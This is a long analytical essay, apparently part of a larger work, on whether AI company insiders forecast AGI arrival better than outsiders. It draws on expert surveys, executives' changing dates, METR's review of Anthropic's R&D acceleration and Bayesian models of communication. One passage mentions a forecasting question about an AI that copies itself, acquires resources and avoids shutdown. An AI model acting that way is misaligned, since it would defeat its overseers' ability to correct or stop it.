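If insiders' private information matters much for AGI forecasts, people at AI companies should on average forecast differently from outsiders who follow the field closely. A survey can test this more fairly than comparing Amodei with Hassabis, because everyone answers the same question using the same definition, and few respondents need to impress investors. The best data come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025.

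### How the panel works

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute sends the same people a new set of questions about AI every month for at least three years. The first three surveys covered 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Part of participants' pay depends on their accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

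On many questions, people give a range as well as a central forecast. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance that it would assist with at least 9%. These ranges let the researchers separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. Individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts, and disagreement 51%.

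Two forecasters can disagree sharply even when the variance between their forecasts is no larger than the variance within each one. Suppose Rosa's forecast for the year AGI arrives is a bell curve centred on 2030, and Sam's is centred on 2040, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The variance within each forecast is 5², or 25. The variance between the two centres is also 25, because each is 5 years from the midpoint. Rosa gives an 84% chance that AGI arrives by 2035, and Sam gives 16%. Yet if they settled their disagreement and both adopted a curve centred on 2035 with the same 5-year standard deviation, the standard deviation of their combined forecast would fall only from about 7 years to 5.

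So even if everyone on the panel agreed, a lot of uncertainty would remain. Private information could also be useful without bringing the panel's forecasts closer together, if it made each person less unsure.

### Company staff and other experts

*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reports that the four groups of experts gave similar answers. The researchers compared every pair of groups on each question where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Many of the comparisons overlap, so it is hard to say whether the excess is more than luck. The researchers found no sign that people in the industry were systematically more optimistic.

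This is weak evidence about insiders because most of the industry group don't work at the leading companies. Only 20 of the 76 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. Another 21 work for other prominent AI companies or helped build leading models. The comparison treats all 76 as one group. If the 20 expected a milestone four years earlier than the outsiders did, and the other 56 agreed with the outsiders, the industry average would be only about one year earlier.

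The panel would probably miss a difference that small. If people's dates for the milestone have a standard deviation of 10 years, a comparison of two groups of 76 has an 80% chance of detecting a gap between their averages only if the gap is about four and a half years. Comparing the 20 with all the other experts would require a gap of about six and a half years. Shlegeris estimated that insiders were about 2.5 months ahead of him, and no survey of this size could detect that advantage in AGI forecasts. A large, consistent difference might still show up over many questions.

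People who make similar forecasts can also have different reasons for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the November and December 2025 survey on possible signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Experts and superforecasters mostly made similar forecasts, such as more data centers and higher company valuations per employee. But some attributed the high valuations and rapid construction to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring. The two groups would react very differently to the same internal test result.

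A smaller survey, which took respondents eight hours on average, also found little difference between groups. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 69 economists and 38 superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The average was 16% among industry staff and policy researchers, whom the study mostly combines, 14% among economists and 13% among superforecasters. Within the combined group, a quarter of people gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more.

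The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. In the rapid scenario, the median member of the industry and policy group expected US growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while the median economist expected 3.5%. Even if an insider could tell them exactly how good the next models would be, most of their disagreement about growth would remain. However, the method probably understates disagreement about AI itself because it merges the "slow" and "moderate" scenarios, so two people who disagreed strongly about which of those was more likely would count as agreeing about AI progress.

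Very few of the people invited took part in either study. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. LEAP's list of industry professionals began with 561 names and grew to 1,640, of whom 57 took part. That is under 4%, compared with 8–11% for the other three groups. The industry group has more than 57 members partly because the institute later sorted people by their current jobs. Murphy and colleagues adjust for differences they can observe and say this doesn't change their main conclusions, but they can't adjust for what people know. Someone working on an AI company's most secret project has good reasons to decline a survey about the future of AI, or to answer it without using their private knowledge.

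### The distance from company leaders

LEAP asked directly about AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The next two surveys, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, were about risks and benefits, not AGI dates.

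The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave even odds that it would happen by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their even-odds year, on the same assumption, was 2047. The institute's heading presents 2050 as the median forecast without stating the assumption. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give only a 40% chance by 2050, and wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

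Either way, the panel's forecast is more than 20 years later than Hassabis's estimate of 2028 or 2029. In 2026, the company leaders who gave a rough date were within about three years of one another, much closer to each other than to the panel. This might suggest that the leaders have all seen something the panel hasn't.

But outsiders differ from one another by just as much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group of forecasters, most of whom had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Their median date was about 20 years earlier than LEAP's, even though their target was harder, since it seems to include physical work. Few people in either group have probably seen much of the companies' private results. The difference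 probably comes mostly from who chose to take part. Company leaders are self-selected too, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or run a company that tries to build it.

Definitions also explain part of the gap between the leaders and the panel. A leader might expect a system to meet LEAP's standard of ability in 2029, but expect it to remain too expensive, or too dangerous to sell, for several more years. The panel would then need time to agree that it was AGI.

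LEAP's best-known comparison with company leaders is harder to use. Its first three surveys included a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose this scenario in 2030 as the closest match to the world. The original report presented the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance that the world would most closely match the scenario, an error the blogger titotal describes in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute has since corrected the wording.

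Someone might answer 23% because they think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid", or because they are sure that progress won't be rapid but expect 23% of the panel to say that it was. titotal thinks many respondents probably misread the question, and one superforecaster has said that he did. Wording can matter a lot, as it did in the survey by Grace and colleagues, where it changed researchers' AGI dates by decades. The corrected figure suggests that most panelists doubted the leaders' forecasts, but it doesn't show how likely they thought rapid progress was.

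The contrast is clearer for jobs. The median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with the 6.8% implied by past trends. In May 2025, Amodei had warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. But he was describing a possibility, and a panelist who expected 2% growth might agree that it could happen.

### Whether evidence and discussion narrow the gap

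LEAP's eighth survey also repeated a question from its first, so the same people's answers can be compared before and after nine months of news. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The table shows the average expected level for people who answered both times.

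| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Over the same period, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. All three groups could have read the same news, though the public probably read less of it. So shared evidence may well have brought experts and superforecasters, the two best-informed groups, closer together.

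Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much. If they had all seen the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, they should have moved in the same direction. Some of these changes must be noise, because few people would give the same answer to a vague question nine months later, but it would be surprising if none came from different interpretations of the evidence.

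The institute had tested the effect of long discussion in 2023 and later published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. They discussed each other's arguments over several weeks and looked for questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. Because the exercise was about risk, it bears on AGI timelines only indirectly.

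| Group | Median risk before | Median risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The sceptics barely changed their forecasts. At the end, the worried group's odds of catastrophe were still about 200 times the sceptics' odds, a much wider gap than the one between Gina and Hal. One of the best questions the participants found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

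The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would eventually do severe harm to humanity, and the median worried participant gave 40%. This suggests that much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such harm. But the institute chose only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed so strongly. The arguments they exchanged were also mostly public already, so colleagues who share an unreleased model might learn more from each other.

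The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger exercise, had a similar result. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of discussion between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but few people changed their minds much.

### How the forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Most participants weren't AI company insiders, and the questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the result is weak evidence about the value of inside access to AI.

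Both groups underestimated AI progress on three standard tests, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. They were further off about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

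LEAP's forecasters have made similar mistakes. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the forecast, about five years early. That score came from solving 5 of only 15 problems, so luck may have played a part.

An OpenAI employee who had already tried GPT-5.2 on similar problems would have known that the median forecast was far too low. But a quarter of the superforecasters, presumably without such access, had predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030. On this question, expecting fast progress was a good substitute for private information.

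In a similar case in the spring of 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The longest on record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

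Someone who had known that figure in April could have beaten most of the panel on this question. The figure would have been less useful for forecasting when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, because that depends on how fast task lengths grow. The median expert gave 2030 and the median superforecaster gave 2028. If task lengths doubled every 5.5 months, the slower rate that Kokotajlo had previously assumed, they would go from Mythos's figure to eight hours in about seven and a half months. A panelist who expected this to take until 2030 must either have thought that growth would slow sharply or not have extrapolated the trend.

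In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave more than 81%. Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems had been solved when LEAP began. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and the computer-checked proof that VentureBeat reported, produced with AI's help, came in November 2026, 14 years before the deadline.

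Few people on the panel can have expected the event within 18 months, though a forecast of 60% isn't wrong just because it happened. Mills says that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude for the proof. That version almost certainly didn't exist when the panel answered, so even an insider with full access to Anthropic's systems couldn't have tested it. The experts who gave more than 81% in 2025 must have relied on their beliefs about AI progress in general.

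## Whether insiders' forecasts move together, and who moves first

Two insiders' forecasts can stay six years apart because nothing the insiders see changes either forecast, or because everything they see moves both equally. A record of their revisions can distinguish these cases, but the size of their disagreement at a single time can't. It also helps to know whether outsiders, who had to wait for the news, revised their forecasts at the same time as the insiders or later.

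### How the dates moved

*AI that can match humans at any task will be here* (Browne, 2025) reported in March 2025 that Hassabis expected AGI in the next five or ten years. He gave the same range in a *60 Minutes* interview (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*) and again at Davos in January 2026. Repeating the range at Davos in effect moved his forecast ten months later than the one reported in March.

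He then moved his AGI forecast much earlier, according to The Paper, a Chinese news site. In April 2026 he said AGI was very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take a year at most. In October he said two to three years.

| When | Years away | Calendar years | Middle of the range |
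|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 5–10 | 2030–2035 | Late 2032 |
| January 2026 | 5–10 | 2031–2036 | Mid-2033 |
| June 2026 | 3–5 | 2029–2031 | Mid-2030 |
| October 2026 | 2–3 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Spring 2029 |

Between January and October, the midpoint of his range for AGI fell from seven and a half years away to two and a half. Nine months of that five-year drop came from the passage of time. If he had kept his January forecast, he would have said in October that AGI was about four to nine years away. The other four and a quarter years came from a change in his forecast.

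His opinion may have changed less than his public statements suggest. At Davos he also gave even odds by the end of the decade, which is much earlier than the middle of "five to ten years". Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, and according to 程, his estimate was three to five years by early 2026.

Amodei's date has hardly moved. In January 2025 he expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two or three years. A year later he said one to two. The middle of both ranges is mid-2027. He may have changed his mind since then, but he was still listed at 2026 to 2027 in October.

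How far Amodei and Hassabis converged in 2026 therefore depends on which version of Hassabis's earlier view one uses. If Amodei's central date is still mid-2027, their forecasts in October were about one and three-quarter years apart.

| Hassabis's view in January 2026 | Central date | Gap to Amodei then | Narrowing by October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to ten years | Mid-2033 | 6 years | 4¼ years |
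| Even odds by the end of the decade | End of 2030 | 3½ years | 1¾ years |
| Three to five years, as some later reports have it | Early 2030 | 2½ years | ¾ year |

The gap between Hassabis's and Amodei's forecasts narrowed in every version of the comparison, and only Hassabis's forecast changed. Amodei's median may well be later than the middle of his range, in which case the gap could have closed completely.

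LeCun's forecast is harder to date. In October 2024 he said "several years if not a decade", which centres very roughly on 2031, and in 2026 he has talked more about why he thinks language models won't work than about dates. 程 says, somewhat mockingly, that LeCun hopes to show within five years, at best, that he is on the right path. That would put human-level AI later than 2031.

If 2031 is still LeCun's central date, Hassabis's forecast was about two and a half years later than his in January and almost two years earlier in October. The gap would be slightly smaller, but only because Hassabis's forecast moved from after LeCun's to before it. If LeCun now expects human-level AI later than 2031, the October gap is wider. The gap between LeCun and Amodei, about three and a half years measured from the 2024 forecast, shows no sign of narrowing.

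### What the convergence shows

The formula from the example of Ivy and Jack gives a rough measure of how much shared evidence it would take to bring Hassabis this close to Amodei. With the largest estimate of the narrowing, w is 1 − 1.75/6, or about 0.7, and with the smallest it is 0.3. In that model, evidence pointing to mid-2027 would leave Amodei's forecast unchanged and move Hassabis's towards it, as seems to have happened.

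But the model doesn't show where the evidence came from. Amodei and Hassabis work for rivals, so most of the evidence they share is public. Each company's private evidence could also bring their forecasts closer together, if both companies saw the same thing in their own AI systems, but it could just as easily move the forecasts further apart.

People without inside access also moved their forecasts in the same directions at about the same times. Kokotajlo, by then an outsider, moved his median for AGI from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that he and Lifland had both brought their forecasts forward by about a year and a half. Hassabis's date also moved later during 2025, then earlier from April 2026. Public evidence, such as the rapid improvement of coding agents, could explain both patterns.

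Some of Hassabis's evidence may have been private. According to The Paper, he based his October date partly on evidence from Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. Isomorphic has several drug candidates in the studies that precede human trials, and he presumably knows much more about them than outsiders do. But the company had already published the main technical claim in February, that its system predicted how drug molecules bind to proteins more than twice as accurately as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases.

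Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that he was "updating nearer and nearer". A perfect Bayesian couldn't expect to keep doing this, because someone who expects the next piece of news to bring the date closer should move the date now. If Hassabis expects to keep moving in the same direction, his current date is probably too late by his own reasoning. His record alone can't establish that, because three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

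### A timing test

A better way to look for the effect of private information is to compare four dates:

- when a capability first existed inside a company
- when the public learned about it
- when insiders revised their forecasts
- when well-informed outsiders revised theirs.

If insiders revise their forecasts while the capability is still secret, and outsiders make a similar change after it becomes public, knowing about it early was probably useful to the insiders. If everyone revises after the release, the early knowledge had little effect on insiders' forecasts. Outsiders might even revise before the release, because they extrapolated a public trend or heard a rumour.

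Few insiders publish dated forecasts, so the test is possible in only a few cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland are unusually helpful because they have published records of their median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, going back years, and Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for part of that time.

| Private information | Known inside | Made public | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | March 2023 | Kokotajlo went from 2029 to 2027 by December 2022 | Lifland went from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 |
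| o1 | About November 2023 | September 2024 | Kokotajlo stayed at 2027 | Lifland went to 2035 by mid-2024 and 2032 by December |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | No new date from Amodei | Kokotajlo and Lifland moved earlier by 2 April, then very little by August |
| Faster progress at Anthropic | By August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | No new date from Amodei | Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues moved much earlier by 10 November |

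The GPT-4 case comes closest to passing the test. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, and by that December, when GPT-4 was still secret, he had moved his forecast date two years closer. Lifland moved his by much more, and he thinks GPT-4 was probably one of the reasons. But ChatGPT had come out at the end of November, so Kokotajlo could have been reacting to public information. Lifland's record also has no entry between July 2022 and January 2024, so he too may have changed his forecast before GPT-4 was public.

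With o1, the pattern is nearly the opposite. Kokotajlo forecast 2027 in November 2023 and again in January and February 2024, when OpenAI already had its new method for teaching models to reason. He may not have known about it, or he may have expected something like it. Lifland, an outsider, moved his forecast three years earlier before o1's release and another three years earlier by the end of 2024.

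Lifland says he made the first of these changes at least partly because he spent time with people who had shorter timelines. If some of them worked at AI companies, he could have picked up private information from their opinions without anyone revealing a secret, much as in Aumann's theorem. He attributes the later change to an early version of his group's forecasting model and to unexpectedly high scores on a test of AI research skills.

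The test clearly missed something here, because o1 was very informative about what came next. In April 2026, 19 months after the public first saw o1, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Someone at OpenAI in early 2024 had a good chance of seeing the acceleration coming, whether or not any insider changed a forecast date because of it.

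The case of Mythos Preview has clearer dates, and it suggests that knowing about the model before its announcement was of little value for long-range forecasts. Five days before Anthropic announced the model, the AI Futures Project published shorter timelines, based mostly on public evidence such as the strength of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its forecasters also gave a little weight to company researchers who kept saying, in public and in private, that automated AI research was close.

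Once Mythos was public, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) could take it into account, as insiders already could. But in August they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. By extrapolating public trends, they had apparently allowed for something like Mythos before they knew it existed.

The mathematics model of 2026 would be a natural fifth case, but OpenAI hasn't said when the model first worked. It published the 722 papers in October. Brockman talked about the "AGI era" a month earlier, which might mean he had already seen the results. But he was also launching Astra that day, so he had a simpler reason to say it.

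This is a very small sample. Nearly all the dated forecasts come from two colleagues who became well known for expecting AGI soon. An insider who saw a disappointing secret result and quietly moved their forecast from 2030 to 2045 would probably never appear in such a table.

### When outsiders looked inside Anthropic

The last case in the table is the most useful because a group of outsiders got access to a company's private evidence, and other outsiders then said how much the findings changed their forecasts.

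The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for the work free of charge.

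They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

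Five days after METR published this, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Its new milestone was a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group member who expected the fastest progress, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI down.

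They named METR's report as the biggest reason. By their calculation, it implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that the speedup would be that large by November.

This is strong evidence that private information has some value for forecasting. People who had followed AI closely for years, and had already taken the public evidence into account, shifted their forecasts by a year or more when they learned something from inside one company.

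The findings also seem to have brought them closer together. In January, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were about four years apart. In November, everyone in the group gave between a 35% and a 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. But some of the change may be because, since August, they have explicitly forecast how fast AI could progress without a deliberate slowdown, which they hadn't clearly done before.

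Moderate evidence could have had this effect. A forecaster who went from a 30% to a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2028 would have needed a Bayes factor of only 3.5, slightly less than Ann and Ben got from the car's slow start.

### Secret or just not believed

Anthropic had already made a version of METR's main finding public in August, when it said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private report's figures to calculate 1.97 for one of Anthropic's main indicators.

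So outsiders could have read in August that the factor was below two, and insiders knew it was roughly two. That difference looks too small to move a forecast by more than a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that many of the November revisions were overdue, and asks whether people really needed three METR staff to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace.

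They had some reason to wait. Much of the earlier evidence came from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI helped them, and the average answer had risen from 1.25 times in September 2025 to 4 times with Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd accepted that the speed-up was growing quickly but doubted its size, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In May, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's summary of one of these surveys for counting a missing answer as a "no". In August, Kokotajlo took such doubts into account and put the speed-up for coding at 2 times, half the staff's average estimate.

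METR may therefore have helped most by making outsiders believe something they had already heard. Hassabis may similarly discount Anthropic's account of its own progress, which could partly explain why he and Amodei disagree.

People who accepted METR's findings still drew different conclusions. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

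Since January 2025, Amodei has given a date close to the outsiders' new ones, but he can't have based it on seeing the acceleration METR measured in Anthropic's data. That acceleration came after October 2025, when METR's comparison period ended, and so at least nine months after he chose his date. He expected a feedback loop and may have been right, but that is evidence for his view of how AI develops, not for the value of the private results he had at the time. Nobody yet knows whether his date is right.

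### People who gained or lost access

If private information strongly affects timelines, people should change their forecasts when they join or leave a company. Kokotajlo shortened his forecast by two years after he joined OpenAI, which fits this, though ChatGPT could also explain the change. After he left in the spring of 2024, his median stayed at 2027 until February 2025, when it moved to 2028. By January 2026 it had moved to the end of 2030.

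Kokotajlo's later dates probably owe much more to arguments about the evidence than to the loss of OpenAI's secrets. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland moved his median later by about three and a half years, compared with about two and a half for Kokotajlo, even though Lifland was an outsider throughout and had no access to lose. The two men also influenced each other. Kokotajlo said that the main reason for his move to 2028 was an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing about the gap between test scores and real work.

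LeCun's view of language models didn't visibly change after he left Meta, but he hadn't worked closely on Meta's models, so he lost little relevant evidence by leaving.

Hassabis kept his access when his job changed. According to 程, Google said that after August he would spend more time on AGI strategy and scientific research. He gave his earliest date about two months later. He may have been looking more closely at Google's newest models by then, but he had already shifted to an earlier date in the spring, while he was still running the company.

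The METR team had more access than any of these people lost, although only for 11 weeks and never to everything. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so METR's staff are among the few outsiders who have seen it. They wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

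Even after seeing it, METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate of progress were as low as 1.3 times the old rate or as high as 3 times. In one year, the lower rate would produce about 16 months of progress at the old pace, and the higher rate three years.

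## What an outsider can learn from an insider's forecast

Few outsiders will get the access that METR's staff had at Anthropic. The rest have to rely on what insiders say, and an insider's date for AGI reflects both what that person has seen and what they already believed. Outsiders usually don't know what the insider believed beforehand, so they can't easily tell how much the private evidence affected the forecast.

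### Separating evidence from priors

Ivy and Jack, from an earlier example, each took a weighted average of a prior and a signal:

stated date = (1 − w) × prior + w × signal

Ivy's prior was centred on 2030 and Jack's on 2050. Suppose they now see different private signals, each gives the signal a weight of 0.5, and both announce 2040. A listener who knows their priors can rearrange the formula:

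signal = (stated date − (1 − w) × prior) / w

Ivy's signal must have pointed to 2050 and Jack's to 2030, so the same date is evidence for late AGI when Ivy gives it and for early AGI when Jack does. A listener who knew neither of them couldn't tell which it was evidence for.

Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, work out how much this uncertainty costs the listener. In the terms used here, their result is

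error variance = signal variance + ((1 − w) / w)² × variance of the guess about the prior

The first term comes from noise in the insider's own evidence. The second comes from the listener's guess about the insider's prior, since each year of error in that guess becomes (1 − w)/w years of error in the recovered signal. In the table, the insider's prior has a standard deviation of 10 years, as Ivy's and Jack's did, and the listener's guess of its centre is also typically off by 10 years (a variance of 100).

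| Typical error of the insider's signal | w | Error variance if the listener sees the evidence | Error variance if the listener hears only the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.8 | 25 | 31 |
| 10 years | 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 years | 0.2 | 400 | 2,000 |

An insider's date conveys almost all of their evidence when that evidence is strong, because the date is mostly based on it, but very little when the evidence is weak. For example, a listener whose own forecast has a standard deviation of 10 years should give the weakest signal in the table a weight of 20% after seeing it directly, but only about 5% after hearing the insider's date. So if insiders know only a little more than outsiders about when AGI will arrive, outsiders can learn even less than that from the insiders' dates.

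The calculation also assumes that the listener knows w. In Sethi and Yildiz's model, everyone can see how well informed everyone else is, which isn't true of AI companies. If Jack moves from 2050 to 2048, he may have strong evidence pointing to mid-2047 (with a w of 0.8) or weak evidence pointing to 2040 (with a w of 0.2).

### Well informed or well understood

A listener can learn more from someone with worse evidence if that person's prior is well known. The date given by the insider in the middle row of the table leaves the listener with an error variance of 200. An outside forecaster whose evidence has a variance of 150 is a better source if the listener knows that forecaster's prior exactly. Sethi and Yildiz compare this to polling, where a small poll with a known bias can be more useful than a large one with an unknown bias.

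Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts are unusually easy to interpret because the two also publish their past forecasts and the model behind them. An executive who gives one date on stage has more inside information than they do, but that date is much harder to interpret.

Listeners come to understand a speaker by hearing their opinions on many questions. An opinion reveals most about the speaker's prior when the speaker knows little about the question and the listener knows a lot, because the opinion then reflects less private evidence. A chief executive's old predictions about the economy or a rival's products would be better evidence of whether he is an optimist by temperament than what he said about his own company's next model.

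This works only if a person's forecasts all lean the same way. Sethi and Yildiz assume they do, because their model has a long series of similar questions. AGI is one unusual question, and someone too optimistic about next year's coding scores might not be too optimistic about AGI.

Familiarity also has a drawback, because people in the model return to the speakers they understand, come to understand them better, and eventually stop listening to others who may know more. In simulations with 7 to 15 people, each person ended up relying on only three to five others about 90% of the time. The public may be in a similar position if it keeps hearing from Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun and never from a researcher with better evidence.

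Knowing the public evidence first helps an outsider learn from an insider's forecast. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a listener who hears from speakers of unknown expertise. A well-informed listener can reject claims that are too far from her own evidence, so she is more likely to end up certain of the truth.

### What public discussion leaves hidden

*Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2012) shows that insiders may not reveal their evidence even if they argue in public for a long time. In its model, people honestly announce their estimates, revise them after hearing everyone else's, and repeat until nobody changes. Nobody can see anyone else's prior. If one person's prior also gives no hint of another's, only the first round is informative, because everyone could have calculated the second-round estimates from the first-round ones.

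Such a discussion can even create a disagreement. Suppose Vera and Will both have priors centred on 2035, see evidence that also points to 2035, and announce that date. All the standard deviations are 5 years, so each gives the evidence and the prior equal weight. But Vera believes that people like Will usually start from 2040, so she concludes that his evidence pointed to about 2030 and moves her forecast to 2034. Will believes that people like Vera usually start from 2030, so by the same reasoning he moves his to 2036, two years later than hers.

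The problem gets worse when many people each hold a small piece of the evidence, as employees of an AI company do. Suppose two insiders belong to groups whose priors are on average 10 years apart, and that an estimate based on all the private evidence combined would be off by about 7 years. If everyone knew everyone's prior, the two insiders' forecasts would end up 3.3 years apart on average. If the priors are hidden, the forecasts end up 4 years apart when those two hold all the evidence between them, and almost 9 years apart when 40 people share it. Each of the 40 has so little evidence that their announced forecasts mostly reflect their priors.

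The result changes if priors are correlated. Suppose optimists tend to assume that others are optimists too. An optimist who hears an early date will attribute much of it to the speaker's optimism and move less than a pessimist would, so the size of the reaction reveals the listener's prior. After two rounds, perfectly rational people reach the same beliefs as if they had shared their evidence directly. Sethi and Yildiz consider this speed an artifact of their simple model. They also say that people who can't make these inferences may behave as though priors were uncorrelated, which seems to describe a panel discussion better.

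Still, an interviewer could use the idea by asking insiders about each other's forecasts. If Hassabis explained why Amodei's date didn't change his own, he might reveal whether he thinks Anthropic's evidence is weak or Amodei is an optimist. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) develops a related approach, in which experts interpret each other's beliefs for an analyst who doesn't know what information each of them has. But the approach assumes that the experts share a prior, and AI executives probably don't.

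### Revisions, surprises and reasons

An insider's change of date is usually easier to interpret than the date itself. If the listener knows the old date, it can take the place of the unknown prior:

new date = (1 − w) × old date + w × new signal

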